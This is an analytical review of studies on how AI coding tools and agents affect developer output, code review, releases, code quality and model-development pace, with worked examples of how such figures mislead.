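Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, followed 39 developers for two years at NAV IT, the technology department of Norway's labour and welfare agency. The 25 who used Copilot were more active than the 14 who didn't, but they had been more active before they got it. Their number of commits didn't change significantly after they started using Copilot, although developers felt more productive.

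In *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026), Tomaz, Guenes and Araújo studied three teams at a technology consulting firm for about 13 months. The number of commits again didn't change, but they argue that AI affected the teams in ways that activity counts can't capture.

These studies are better evidence against a very large gain than against a modest one. If each developer's commit count naturally moved up or down by about 50% between the two periods, a comparison of 25 users with 14 non-users would have a 95% confidence interval of about 33 points either way, so it would usually miss a real gain of 15%. Commits are also a poor measure of useful work. Both studies tested earlier tools, so they are weak evidence about agents in 2026.

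### Signs of a misleading internal study

Comparing a tool's enthusiasts with everyone else is probably the most common mistake. Jellyfish's *What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering* reports that daily Cursor users merged 10.3 pull requests a month while their peers merged 7.0. Jellyfish calls this 33% higher, but the difference is 47%, and the company seems to have divided by the wrong number. Either way, people who use a code editor every day write code every day, so they may have merged more pull requests even without Cursor. The developers at NAV IT show why the first thing to ask for is the same people's output before they had the tool.

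A team's output can rise simply because its new hires learn the code. A team might have seven established engineers who each merge 10 pull requests a month and three new ones who each merge 2, for a total of 76. If the new engineers each merge 9 six months later, the total rises to 97, a 28% gain with no help from AI. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared gains by length of service, they left out engineers with less than six months at Microsoft. The remaining first-year engineers still showed such a large gain that the researchers suspect some of it came from settling into the job.

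Comparing pull requests with finished tasks can help show whether developers are splitting their work into smaller pull requests. In Jellyfish's data, daily Cursor users completed 27% more issues a month than their peers (8.0 versus 6.3) but merged 47% more pull requests. They merged about 1.3 pull requests per issue, compared with 1.1 for their peers. The Cursor users may have split their work into smaller pull requests, or they may have done more work that nobody had listed as an issue.

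Lines of code are similarly misleading if the count ignores deletions. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of editor logs from 400 AI users and 400 non-users and found that the AI users wrote a lot more code but also deleted a lot more.

A target that staff know about can make any of these measures unreliable. According to Sneider, Coinbase's chief executive fired engineers who hadn't adopted AI tools, so a high adoption rate there is weak evidence that the tools help. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard that ranked colleagues by the tokens they used, and the top user reached 281 billion in 30 days. A company that rewards AI use will record a lot of use that nobody needed. If it rewards pull requests, it will get more of them, some from people splitting their work into smaller pieces. An analyst should therefore find out when staff learned of a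 target and be suspicious of any gain that begins then.

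## How much extra code becomes finished software

Most studies of companies' own records measure output only up to the merged pull request. A merged change still has to be released and used. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage of work that reaches the finished product. If a team writes twice as much code but ships only 10% more features, pass-through is low.

### From commits to releases on GitHub

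Demirer and colleagues tracked developers on public GitHub projects for 30 weeks after they adopted an AI coding tool. They dated each adoption using traces such as a developer's first CLAUDE.md file or first pull request opened by Codex, along with Microsoft's records of Copilot users. To study autocomplete, they used people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when autocomplete was its only feature.

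The study paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active one year earlier and who opened a pull request on the matching date. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so without the pull request condition, ordinary busyness would count as a gain from AI.

To estimate how much busyness still biased the results, they ran the same comparison on two tools that don't use AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, made more commits for only a few weeks. Users of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer, settled at 23% more commits. Some of that increase may come from Docker helping developers, so 23% is a rough upper limit on the bias.

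The table shows how much each measure rose 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents work with the developer, and autonomous agents work alone. The sums come from unrounded figures.

| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
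| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

In the study's best-known results, commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with all three generations of tools, while projects rose by about 50% and releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues got the 180% rise in commits by adding the results for people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 to the results for people who adopted agents in 2025, so they never observed that rise in a single group of developers. The releases row leaves out autonomous agents because the researchers couldn't separate those agents' contribution to releases from the developer's own. A fairer comparison is therefore 145% more commits against 30% more releases, which is still a steep fall.

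The 180% is also an average of each person's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. In this study, the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of adopters, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Weighting each quarter by the number of commits it made lowers the 180% to a little over 100%. The lower figure is more relevant to an employer, who cares about total output.

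The release estimate is less solid than the one for commits. It covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, about one in six Claude Code adopters. Releases rose 29% among these Claude Code adopters but barely changed among people who adopted Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. Release counts can also miss a gain, because a project that publishes monthly will show no increase even if each version contains twice as many fixes.

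Newer models may do better. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The study's GitHub data end in March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the models developers use now.

### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at sites where people get software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Monthly additions to the Chrome Web Store, which offers extensions for Google's browser, grew from about 5,000 in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps on Google Play fell for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and has since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

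For the first three of these stores, the researchers totaled the use that each month's new apps got in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. Total use was flat or falling in all three. On Apple's store, this meant twice as many apps were sharing roughly the same number of users. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

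Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations and can't tell which is right. The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, because AI makes it easy to publish an app without testing or polishing it. Or they may be as good but hard to find, since search rankings and people's attention don't grow with the number of apps. Following the same apps for a year or two would help distinguish the two, because if good apps are only slow to be noticed, some of them should eventually find users, whereas poor ones mostly won't.

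New apps could also make people better off without raising total use, for example if someone swaps a general recipe app for one that suits their diet. The researchers reject this explanation because a growing share of apps attract almost no users. But the number of apps that attract users can rise even as their share falls. If launches on Apple's store doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month and the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Better matching therefore remains possible, though its effect is probably small.

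App store data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own staff or sell to other companies. The evidence is strong for consumer apps but limited for software such as a bank's internal systems.

### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which the scarcest input limits the output. A bicycle factory with a thousand frames and ten wheels can finish five bicycles, and more frames won't help. In software, code is the abundant input, and output is limited by the work of deciding what to build, reviewing changes and preparing a release.

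The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for frames and wheels, which the factory needs in fixed proportions, and very high for two brands of the same tyre. Economists often use this formula for two inputs, here with equal weights:

Y = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is output, C is code, H is the human work that has to go with the code, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between C and H. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If C and H both start at 1, output also starts at 1.

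- If code doubles, C^ρ falls to 1/8. The average of 1/8 and 1 is 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21. Output rises by 21%.
- If code is unlimited, C^ρ falls to zero. The average is 0.5, which gives 1.26. Output rises by 26% and can't go higher.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity σ. With equal weights, it is 100% at σ = 0.5 and 700% at σ = 0.75, and there is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more.

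This calculation is an illustration with a single step. The researchers' full model has six layers, from lines of code up to releases. At each layer above the first, the output of the layer below combines with new human effort, and the layer below has a weight of 0.75 instead of one-half. They chose the weight and the elasticity to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. Starting from the measured 228% rise in lines, the model gives these figures:

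| Layer | Measured rise with autocomplete | Rise in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The model fits well, but two adjustable numbers can fit five points fairly easily, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. In the same model, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must help with more than writing lines. Demirer and colleagues think these agents also speed up later steps, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. If so, better agents could raise the 9% limit as they take on more of the later work.

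The model also holds human effort at each layer fixed, which makes its ceiling too low for a team that can reorganise. Suppose a developer spends half the week coding and half on other work, and AI makes coding instant. If the developer rests in the freed time, output rises by 26%. If all of that time goes into the other work, H doubles and output rises to 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5 times the old level. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a version of the formula in which people shift their time this way. Real teams probably fall in between, since a developer freed from typing can't always review code in an unfamiliar system or decide what customers need.

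### The review bottleneck inside companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used private company code to test how much extra code becomes finished software. Their records, from the measurement firm Jellyfish, cover 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes, reviews, meetings, and tasks in the issue-tracking program Jira.

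Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted them with firms that adopted them later or never did. They argue that the timing depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, though a firm that is eager to ship software may also speed up its approvals.

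Adopting autocomplete and chat assistants raised commits by 9%, but the increases in lines of code and pull requests were too small to distinguish from chance. Coding agents had clearer effects, raising lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Chen and Stratton then counted resolved issues, which teams close once the work is live, and completed epics, Jira's name for whole projects or features. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant. The estimates rule out agents raising output by more than 12%.

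The gain may not have been zero, even though the result isn't statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from no pass-through to roughly half, since an increase of 12% would be about half the rise in pull requests. A gain of 5% would still be worth having. Epics can also take months, and few of these firms could have used agents for much more than a year by the time the data end.

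Firms might also have tackled harder issues once they had agents, which a simple count of issues would miss. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time didn't change. The program may not recognise every kind of added difficulty, but this result makes a large hidden gain less likely. A fall in employment might have meant that fewer people were doing the same work, but they found no significant fall.

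The likeliest obstacle is code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Extra pull requests and extra revisions multiply each other, as an invented team shows:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened in a month | 100 | 123 |
| Share that need a second review | 20% | 30% |
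| Review hours needed, at one hour per review | 120 | 160 |
| Pull requests the team can clear in 120 review hours | 100 | 92 |

The team opens 23% more pull requests but needs a third more time to review them. If its reviewers have only their usual 120 hours, they finish reviewing fewer changes than before, and a queue builds up. The team can avoid this by moving developers from writing to reviewing, but that uses up some of the time the agents saved.

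A manager can check for the same pattern in the company's records by measuring how long pull requests wait for review and how often reviewers send them back. If both rise with the number of pull requests, more agent licences are unlikely to produce more finished software. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving people to the end of the process, where they merge, release and maintain software.

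### Why estimates of the rise in commits run from 20% to 180%

Chen and Stratton found that agents raised commits by 20%, while Demirer and colleagues found that all AI tools together raised them by 180%. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different changes in different people.

Much of the gap comes from what each figure includes. The 180% figure compares using no AI with using three generations of tools, and interactive agents account for 109 of those 180 points. The 20% figure is the effect of agents alone, and many firms already had assistants when they bought agents.

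Chen and Stratton also count a firm as an adopter once it starts using agents, even if many of its engineers don't use them. Demirer and colleagues count individuals who used the tool. If half of a firm's engineers use an agent and each makes 40% more commits, while the other half's output stays the same, the firm's commits rise by 20%.

Many developers in the public GitHub data work on open-source projects only occasionally, and the typical person who adopted Claude Code had made three commits a week on public projects. Someone working alone on a hobby project can commit whatever an agent produces, while an engineer at a company has meetings, colleagues who must approve each change, and customers who complain when something breaks.

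By a rough calculation, these differences are large enough to close the gap. Interactive agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, who are probably most like professionals. Subtracting Docker's 23%, the upper limit for the effect of busy spells, leaves 39%. If half of a firm's engineers used the agent, commits across the firm would rise by about 20%. The exact match is partly luck, because the one-half share is an assumption and Docker's effect may be smaller among very active developers. Microsoft's rollout, in which early users of command-line agents merged 24% more pull requests, also suggests that gains at large companies are closer to 20% than to 180%.

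Chen and Stratton's figures are the better guide to how buying coding agents will change a company's total code output. Demirer and colleagues' figures better show how much an enthusiastic individual can gain and how much of that gain is lost before release.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up finished work comes from Anthropic, a company that makes AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) treats a more capable model as the finished product, so it assesses how quickly Anthropic's models improve.

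METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If the index had been gaining 10 points a year, it would now be gaining 19. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of METR's estimates:

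| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the main analysis covers only uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing assumptions such as how difficult the test questions are, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. The team did not all agree on the final judgement.

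The starting period also affects the result. If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. The lower figure of 1.4, which comes from comparing Anthropic's recent models with a trend that includes its competitors, may be a sign that this happened. METR's alternative explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

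METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, but it thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the largest of these. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share.

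Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state where its conclusions depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR took no payment, but it relies on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some by criticising their redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*) note that the review came as Anthropic prepared for its stock-market listing.

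Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version included two details the public wording left out: a central estimate just under 2 and a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Gains also shrink on the way to the finished product at Anthropic. The company had reported an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, and staff who voted in informal polls in October said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but model progress only roughly doubled.

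In July, Kwa had estimated what the eightfold rise implied. By his formula, researchers who spend half their time coding and use their time sensibly would each be about 2.8 times as productive, and the result barely changes with the elasticity of substitution. Model development also needs computing power, so he estimated that the whole process would run about 1.8 times as fast.

That is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's later figures, but the agreement is weak evidence because Kwa works at METR and lists reasons the real gain might be lower, including longer code for the same job and code that hardly anyone needs. If code output per engineer passed 45 times its 2024 level by the third quarter, the same method would predict a pace nearly three times as fast. Much of the newest code was probably worth far less per line than older code.

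Kwa also argues that the elasticity at Anthropic must be at least 0.5, twice Demirer and colleagues' estimate. If it were 0.3, merging eight times as much code would mean that coding was about 114 times faster and that researchers spent only 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. His argument assumes that people write code only when it is the best use of their time. But researchers who enjoy working with agents may write more code than their research needs, in which case the true elasticity could be lower.

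Anthropic differs from most software companies in ways that should raise pass-through. Its staff are experts in the newest models and use them before anyone else can. Much of their code runs experiments, and a script for an experiment is finished once a researcher has the answer, without needing a release or customers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and now try far more of them. The tests that score a new model also give quicker, clearer results than most software features get. METR warns that even at Anthropic, the link to less clearly defined work is uncertain.

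Companies also differ in which inputs are scarce. A bank or online shop that writes more code needs more reviewer hours, which it can get only by hiring people or moving them from other work. Anthropic also needs computing power to test its ideas, and Kwa estimates that computing power is growing about threefold a year.

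## Checking the quality of AI-assisted code

A new feature is worth less than it seems if it breaks an old one or makes the next one harder to build. Some of these problems show up during code review, and others only after the team has built on the change for months. A company that checks quality only in the first weeks after buying agents will miss many of them.

| When | What a company can check | What the check misses |
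|---|---|---|
| At review | How many pull requests reviewers accept, and how often they ask for corrections | Faults that reviewers overlook, and changes that nobody reviewed |
| In the weeks after release | Fixes, reversals, outages and security flaws | Faults that only unusual use or an attacker would expose |
| Months later | Complexity, duplicated code and hours spent on maintenance | Whether AI or something else caused the change |

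### Which pull requests reviewers accept

AIDev is a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced it in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) with 456,535 pull requests from five agents. It had grown to 932,791 by the time of *VeeReview* (2026). To compare agents with people, Li and colleagues used only projects that at least 500 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked.

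The table compares their results with those of *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which studied 489 Python projects. The second column is calculated from the accepted and rejected shares that Li and colleagues published.

| Who opened the pull request | Popular projects, to June 2025: merged, of all opened | Popular projects: merged, of those decided | Python projects, to November 2025: merged, of those closed | Python projects, adjusted for project |
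|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 83% | about 85% | no estimate |
| Codex | 65% | 75% | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 53% | 62% | 76% | 84% |
| Cursor | 51% | 71% | 54% | 64% |
| Devin | 49% | 50% | 38% | 43% |
| Copilot | 38% | 54% | 69% | 60% |

The first column counts undecided pull requests as failures. About 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still undecided when the data ended, compared with 7% of those written by people, so excluding them raises Copilot's success rate a great deal.

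In the Python projects, before any adjustment, Codex's pull requests were merged more often than people's. Codex's merge rate fell from 90% to 74% once Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for the project, probably because many of its pull requests went to projects that merge nearly everything they receive. After the adjustment, Claude Code had the highest merge rate, though its lead over Codex could be due to chance.

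Acceptance rates depend on the kind of work as much as on the tool. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found a gap of 29 percentage points between the task types that reviewers accepted most and least often. Claude Code's acceptance rate was 92.3% for documentation and 72.6% for new features. A company could therefore raise its acceptance rate by changing which tasks it gives to agents. If reviewers accept 90% of documentation and 70% of features, moving documentation from 20% to 60% of the agents' work raises the overall rate from 74% to 82%, with no improvement in the code.

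A rejected pull request doesn't always contain bad code. Researchers who hand-labelled rejected pull requests from AI agents found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed, according to the literature review in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

A merge also doesn't mean that somebody checked the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects at first merged more than half of agents' pull requests without a review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours. Acceptance rates from 2025 therefore partly reflect how often projects merged code without reviewing it.

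### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real faults from public Python projects. An AI model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a patch. As Epoch AI explains, a program then runs tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

Tests check only the behaviour someone thought to specify. Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects postcodes that contain a space, and an agent fixes it by deleting the spaces. The patch passes a test that enters a postcode with a space. But the warehouse's label printer may need the space, and the agent may have duplicated a function the project already has for tidying postcodes. A maintainer who knows the project would send the patch back.

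METR (2026) measured how often this happens. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much reviewers' judgements differ.

METR allowed for this by dividing the AI's results by 68%, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even with this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge, and maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem at all.

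The agents had one attempt each, whereas a person normally corrects a patch after review, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the one-half figure is out of date for current agents. Someone still has to spend time closing the gap between the two standards.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test to check one specific change, so it may reject a different but valid solution. METR looked for this problem in a small sample and found it in 1 of 27 faults.

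Newer benchmarks are designed to measure directly whether code is good enough to merge. On one, FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on an easier set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest, according to the news digest AI Beat (2026). These results are from June, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

### Fixes in the first month

If review misses a fault, the next sign of it is often a second pull request that repairs the first. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for such repairs within 30 days of a merge. They counted a later pull request only if it changed the same file and either a human annotator or an AI judge, checked against human labels, agreed that it fixed something the first had introduced.

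In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within a week. The same agent wrote about 70% of the fixes to its own work, so people may not have spent much time on them.

The difference is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges, which a team might not notice, but higher volume makes it larger. If a team goes from 100 merged pull requests a month by people to 160 by agents, a 60% increase, these rates imply that fixes rise about 150%, from 2.3 a month to 5.9.

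Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no such penalty. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people and traced later bugs back to the changes that caused them. Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences could be due to chance. The two studies use different projects and different definitions of a fault, and neither assigned tasks at random. If agents got simpler tasks than people, both comparisons make agents look better than they would on equal tasks. The evidence is consistent with a modest rise in faults per change or no rise, but not with a collapse in quality.

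### Security flaws and production failures

Evidence on security is weaker, mostly because automatic searches are unreliable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) searched the lines that agents had changed for patterns linked to vulnerabilities. An early version of one search wrongly flagged ordinary lines that load another part of the same program as path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker read files outside the permitted folder. This inflated the count about 150-fold before the researchers corrected it. They still treat their counts as an upper bound on how often the patterns occur, because a suspicious pattern may not be exploitable.

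Controlled experiments on whether people write more or less secure code with AI have given mixed results, and most tested tools that predate agents. Reviewers seem wary of agents' security-related pull requests. They merge fewer of them and take longer to review them, according to the literature review in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*.

None of these studies measures production failures, which are faults that interrupt a live service. Public projects record fixes but not how many customers lost access beforehand, and companies keep most incident reports private. The 1.62 odds for follow-up fixes don't measure how often outages occur, because a fix might correct a spelling mistake or a failure that stopped every payment. A company's own incident log is much better evidence if the company records which change caused each failure and whether an agent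 wrote it.

Vendors' figures need separate treatment because firms that sell security scanners gain from alarming numbers, while firms that sell agents gain from reassuring ones. Anthropic's report that Claude made more than 800 fixes in one month is encouraging evidence that AI can remove large numbers of faults, but Anthropic chose the example. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) links a score for how maintainable code is to the number of tokens an AI uses to review it. The link is plausible, but one of the researchers works for CodeScene, which sells the score.

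### How complexity can use up a gain

Code can work correctly and still be hard to change. Suppose a team that finishes 20 features a month starts using agents and finishes 24. If the code becomes harder to understand, so that each feature takes 2% longer every month, the team will be back to about 20 after nine months, while also paying for AI tools and maintaining larger, more tangled software.

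*Speed at the Cost of Quality* studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor instruction file and compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file. In the first month, commits rose 55% and lines added rose three- to fivefold. The increase in commits shrank to 15% in the second month, and from the third month the projects no longer produced measurably more than the comparison projects.

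The effects on quality lasted. Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, gave 30% more warnings about possible faults. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose 42% (the study's discussion section gives 25%, which doesn't match its results). Duplicated code didn't change significantly.

Much of this came from having more code. After adjusting for project size, the researchers found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, so by that test the code wasn't measurably worse per line. Complexity was still 9% higher than size and pace could explain.

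They also modeled how complexity affects later output and estimated that multiplying complexity by k multiplies the number of lines added the next month by k^(−0.718).

- If complexity doubles, added lines fall to 2^(−0.718) = 0.61 of their former level, a loss of 39%.
- If complexity rises 42%, as it did after adoption, they fall to 0.78, a loss of 22%.

A 22% loss is serious but too small to explain why the whole gain disappeared. By the same model, complexity would have had to more than quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor.

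The researchers think many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instruction files. This supports the explanation, but developers on projects that were busy for other reasons would also have been more likely to edit those files. In a company, where managers can insist that people keep using a tool, the early gain might last longer and the complexity might build up further.

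### Whether newer agents do better

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied nearly the same method to agents that open their own pull requests, using data up to November 2025. They separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor.

| Average change after the first agent pull request | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
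|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of lines that are comments | +4% | +22% |

Projects new to AI kept much of their gain for at least six months, unlike the Cursor adopters. Projects that already had AI editors gained almost nothing in output, though their code still became more complex. Most companies buying agents in 2026 resemble this second group. But the group is small, and its rise in warnings could be chance. Its code was also unusually complex two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agent must have caused part of the increase in complexity.

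How a team sets up its agents may matter too. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) went back to the projects whose first AI tool was an agent and checked which had saved instructions for AI tools with their code. Complexity rose 53% in projects without instructions and 27% in projects with them, while both groups produced more commits. The researchers acknowledge that teams that write instructions may be more careful in general. Still, writing down a project's conventions takes little effort, so this evidence is enough to make it worth trying.

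Those projects mostly adopted agents in mid-2025. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents do each later change twice, once starting from code the project's developers had written and once from code the agent itself had left after the earlier changes. The task and tests were identical, so any difference came from the starting code.

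Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work than when they built on the developers' code. The gap grew to 14 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed at least one of those tests, and only 1.9% of attempts from such code ended with every test passing. But when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, and the agents' previous changes hadn't already solved the next task, agents did as well as they did from the developers' code.

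On this evidence, broken behaviour causes the next agent more trouble than untidy code does. A team with good tests can address this fairly easily by refusing to merge any change that fails an old test. The agents in the experiment never saw the tests, so a real project that runs its tests automatically should catch many of these faults. The experiment can't show whether complexity causes trouble in the long run, because it used short sequences of small changes, typically 17 lines each, and measured difficulty only for agents. A person who has to understand the code may struggle much sooner.

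### Where quality improves

Coding agents seem to help with writing tests, which developers often skip. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects from January 2025 to April 2026. Across all projects, 60.1% of agent-supported pull requests changed test code, against 59.4% of the others. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high with an agent. For example, if 50% of a project's pull requests made without an agent changed tests, about 62% of those made with one would.

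Agents mainly helped add tests. Agent-supported pull requests were less likely to correct or delete existing tests, so a project may gain tests while some of its old ones go out of date. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the right thing. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build, tests covered the same share of the changed code with or without agents, so the added tests didn't measurably increase checking.

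AI tools also do well at documentation. In the popular AIDev projects, reviewers accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of those written by people. Comments rose 22% in Agarwal and colleagues' second group, which may also help later readers of the code if the comments are accurate.

AI can also check code for faults, and automated reviewers are now common. In Li and colleagues' data, they reviewed 20% of agents' pull requests and 10% of people's, either alone or alongside a human reviewer. But GitHub's own reviewer did 91% of the automated reviews of pull requests by Copilot, which GitHub also makes. A reviewer could easily miss faults introduced by a coding agent from the same vendor, so these reviews are weaker evidence of quality than the same number from an independent tool or a colleague.

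### Measures to track beside the pull-request count

Most companies can get these from records they already keep:

- the share of pull requests merged without a human review, and how many rounds of correction the others needed
- fixes and reversals within 30 days, both per 100 merged pull requests and in total
- production failures and confirmed security flaws, each traced to the change that caused it
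- old tests that a change broke, and tests that someone deleted to get a change through
- warnings and complexity, in total and per 1,000 lines, to separate worse code from more code
- hours spent repairing and maintaining existing software, as a share of all working hours

Each measure needs a baseline from before the company adopted agents and at least six months of data afterwards, because the Cursor projects looked very productive in the first two months. Developers should record an agent's involvement when they open a pull request, because automatic marks often go missing. Repair hours deserve the most attention, because the company can subtract them from the hours that agents save.

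## Results in professional work outside software

Lawyers, accountants, consultants and scientists use the same language models as programmers, but researchers can't run automatic tests on a legal memo as they can on code. They therefore count hours, ask people how much time they saved, or pay experts to grade the results.

### The first experiments

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), an early study of customer support, followed 5,172 workers as they got access at different times to an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, a measure close to useful output.

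Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14% in the 2023 version of the paper, but novice and low-skilled workers gained 34%. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A company's average gain therefore depends on its mix of staff. If novices gain 34% and everyone else gains 5%, a team that is one-third novices gains about 15%, and a team that is one-tenth novices gains about 8%.

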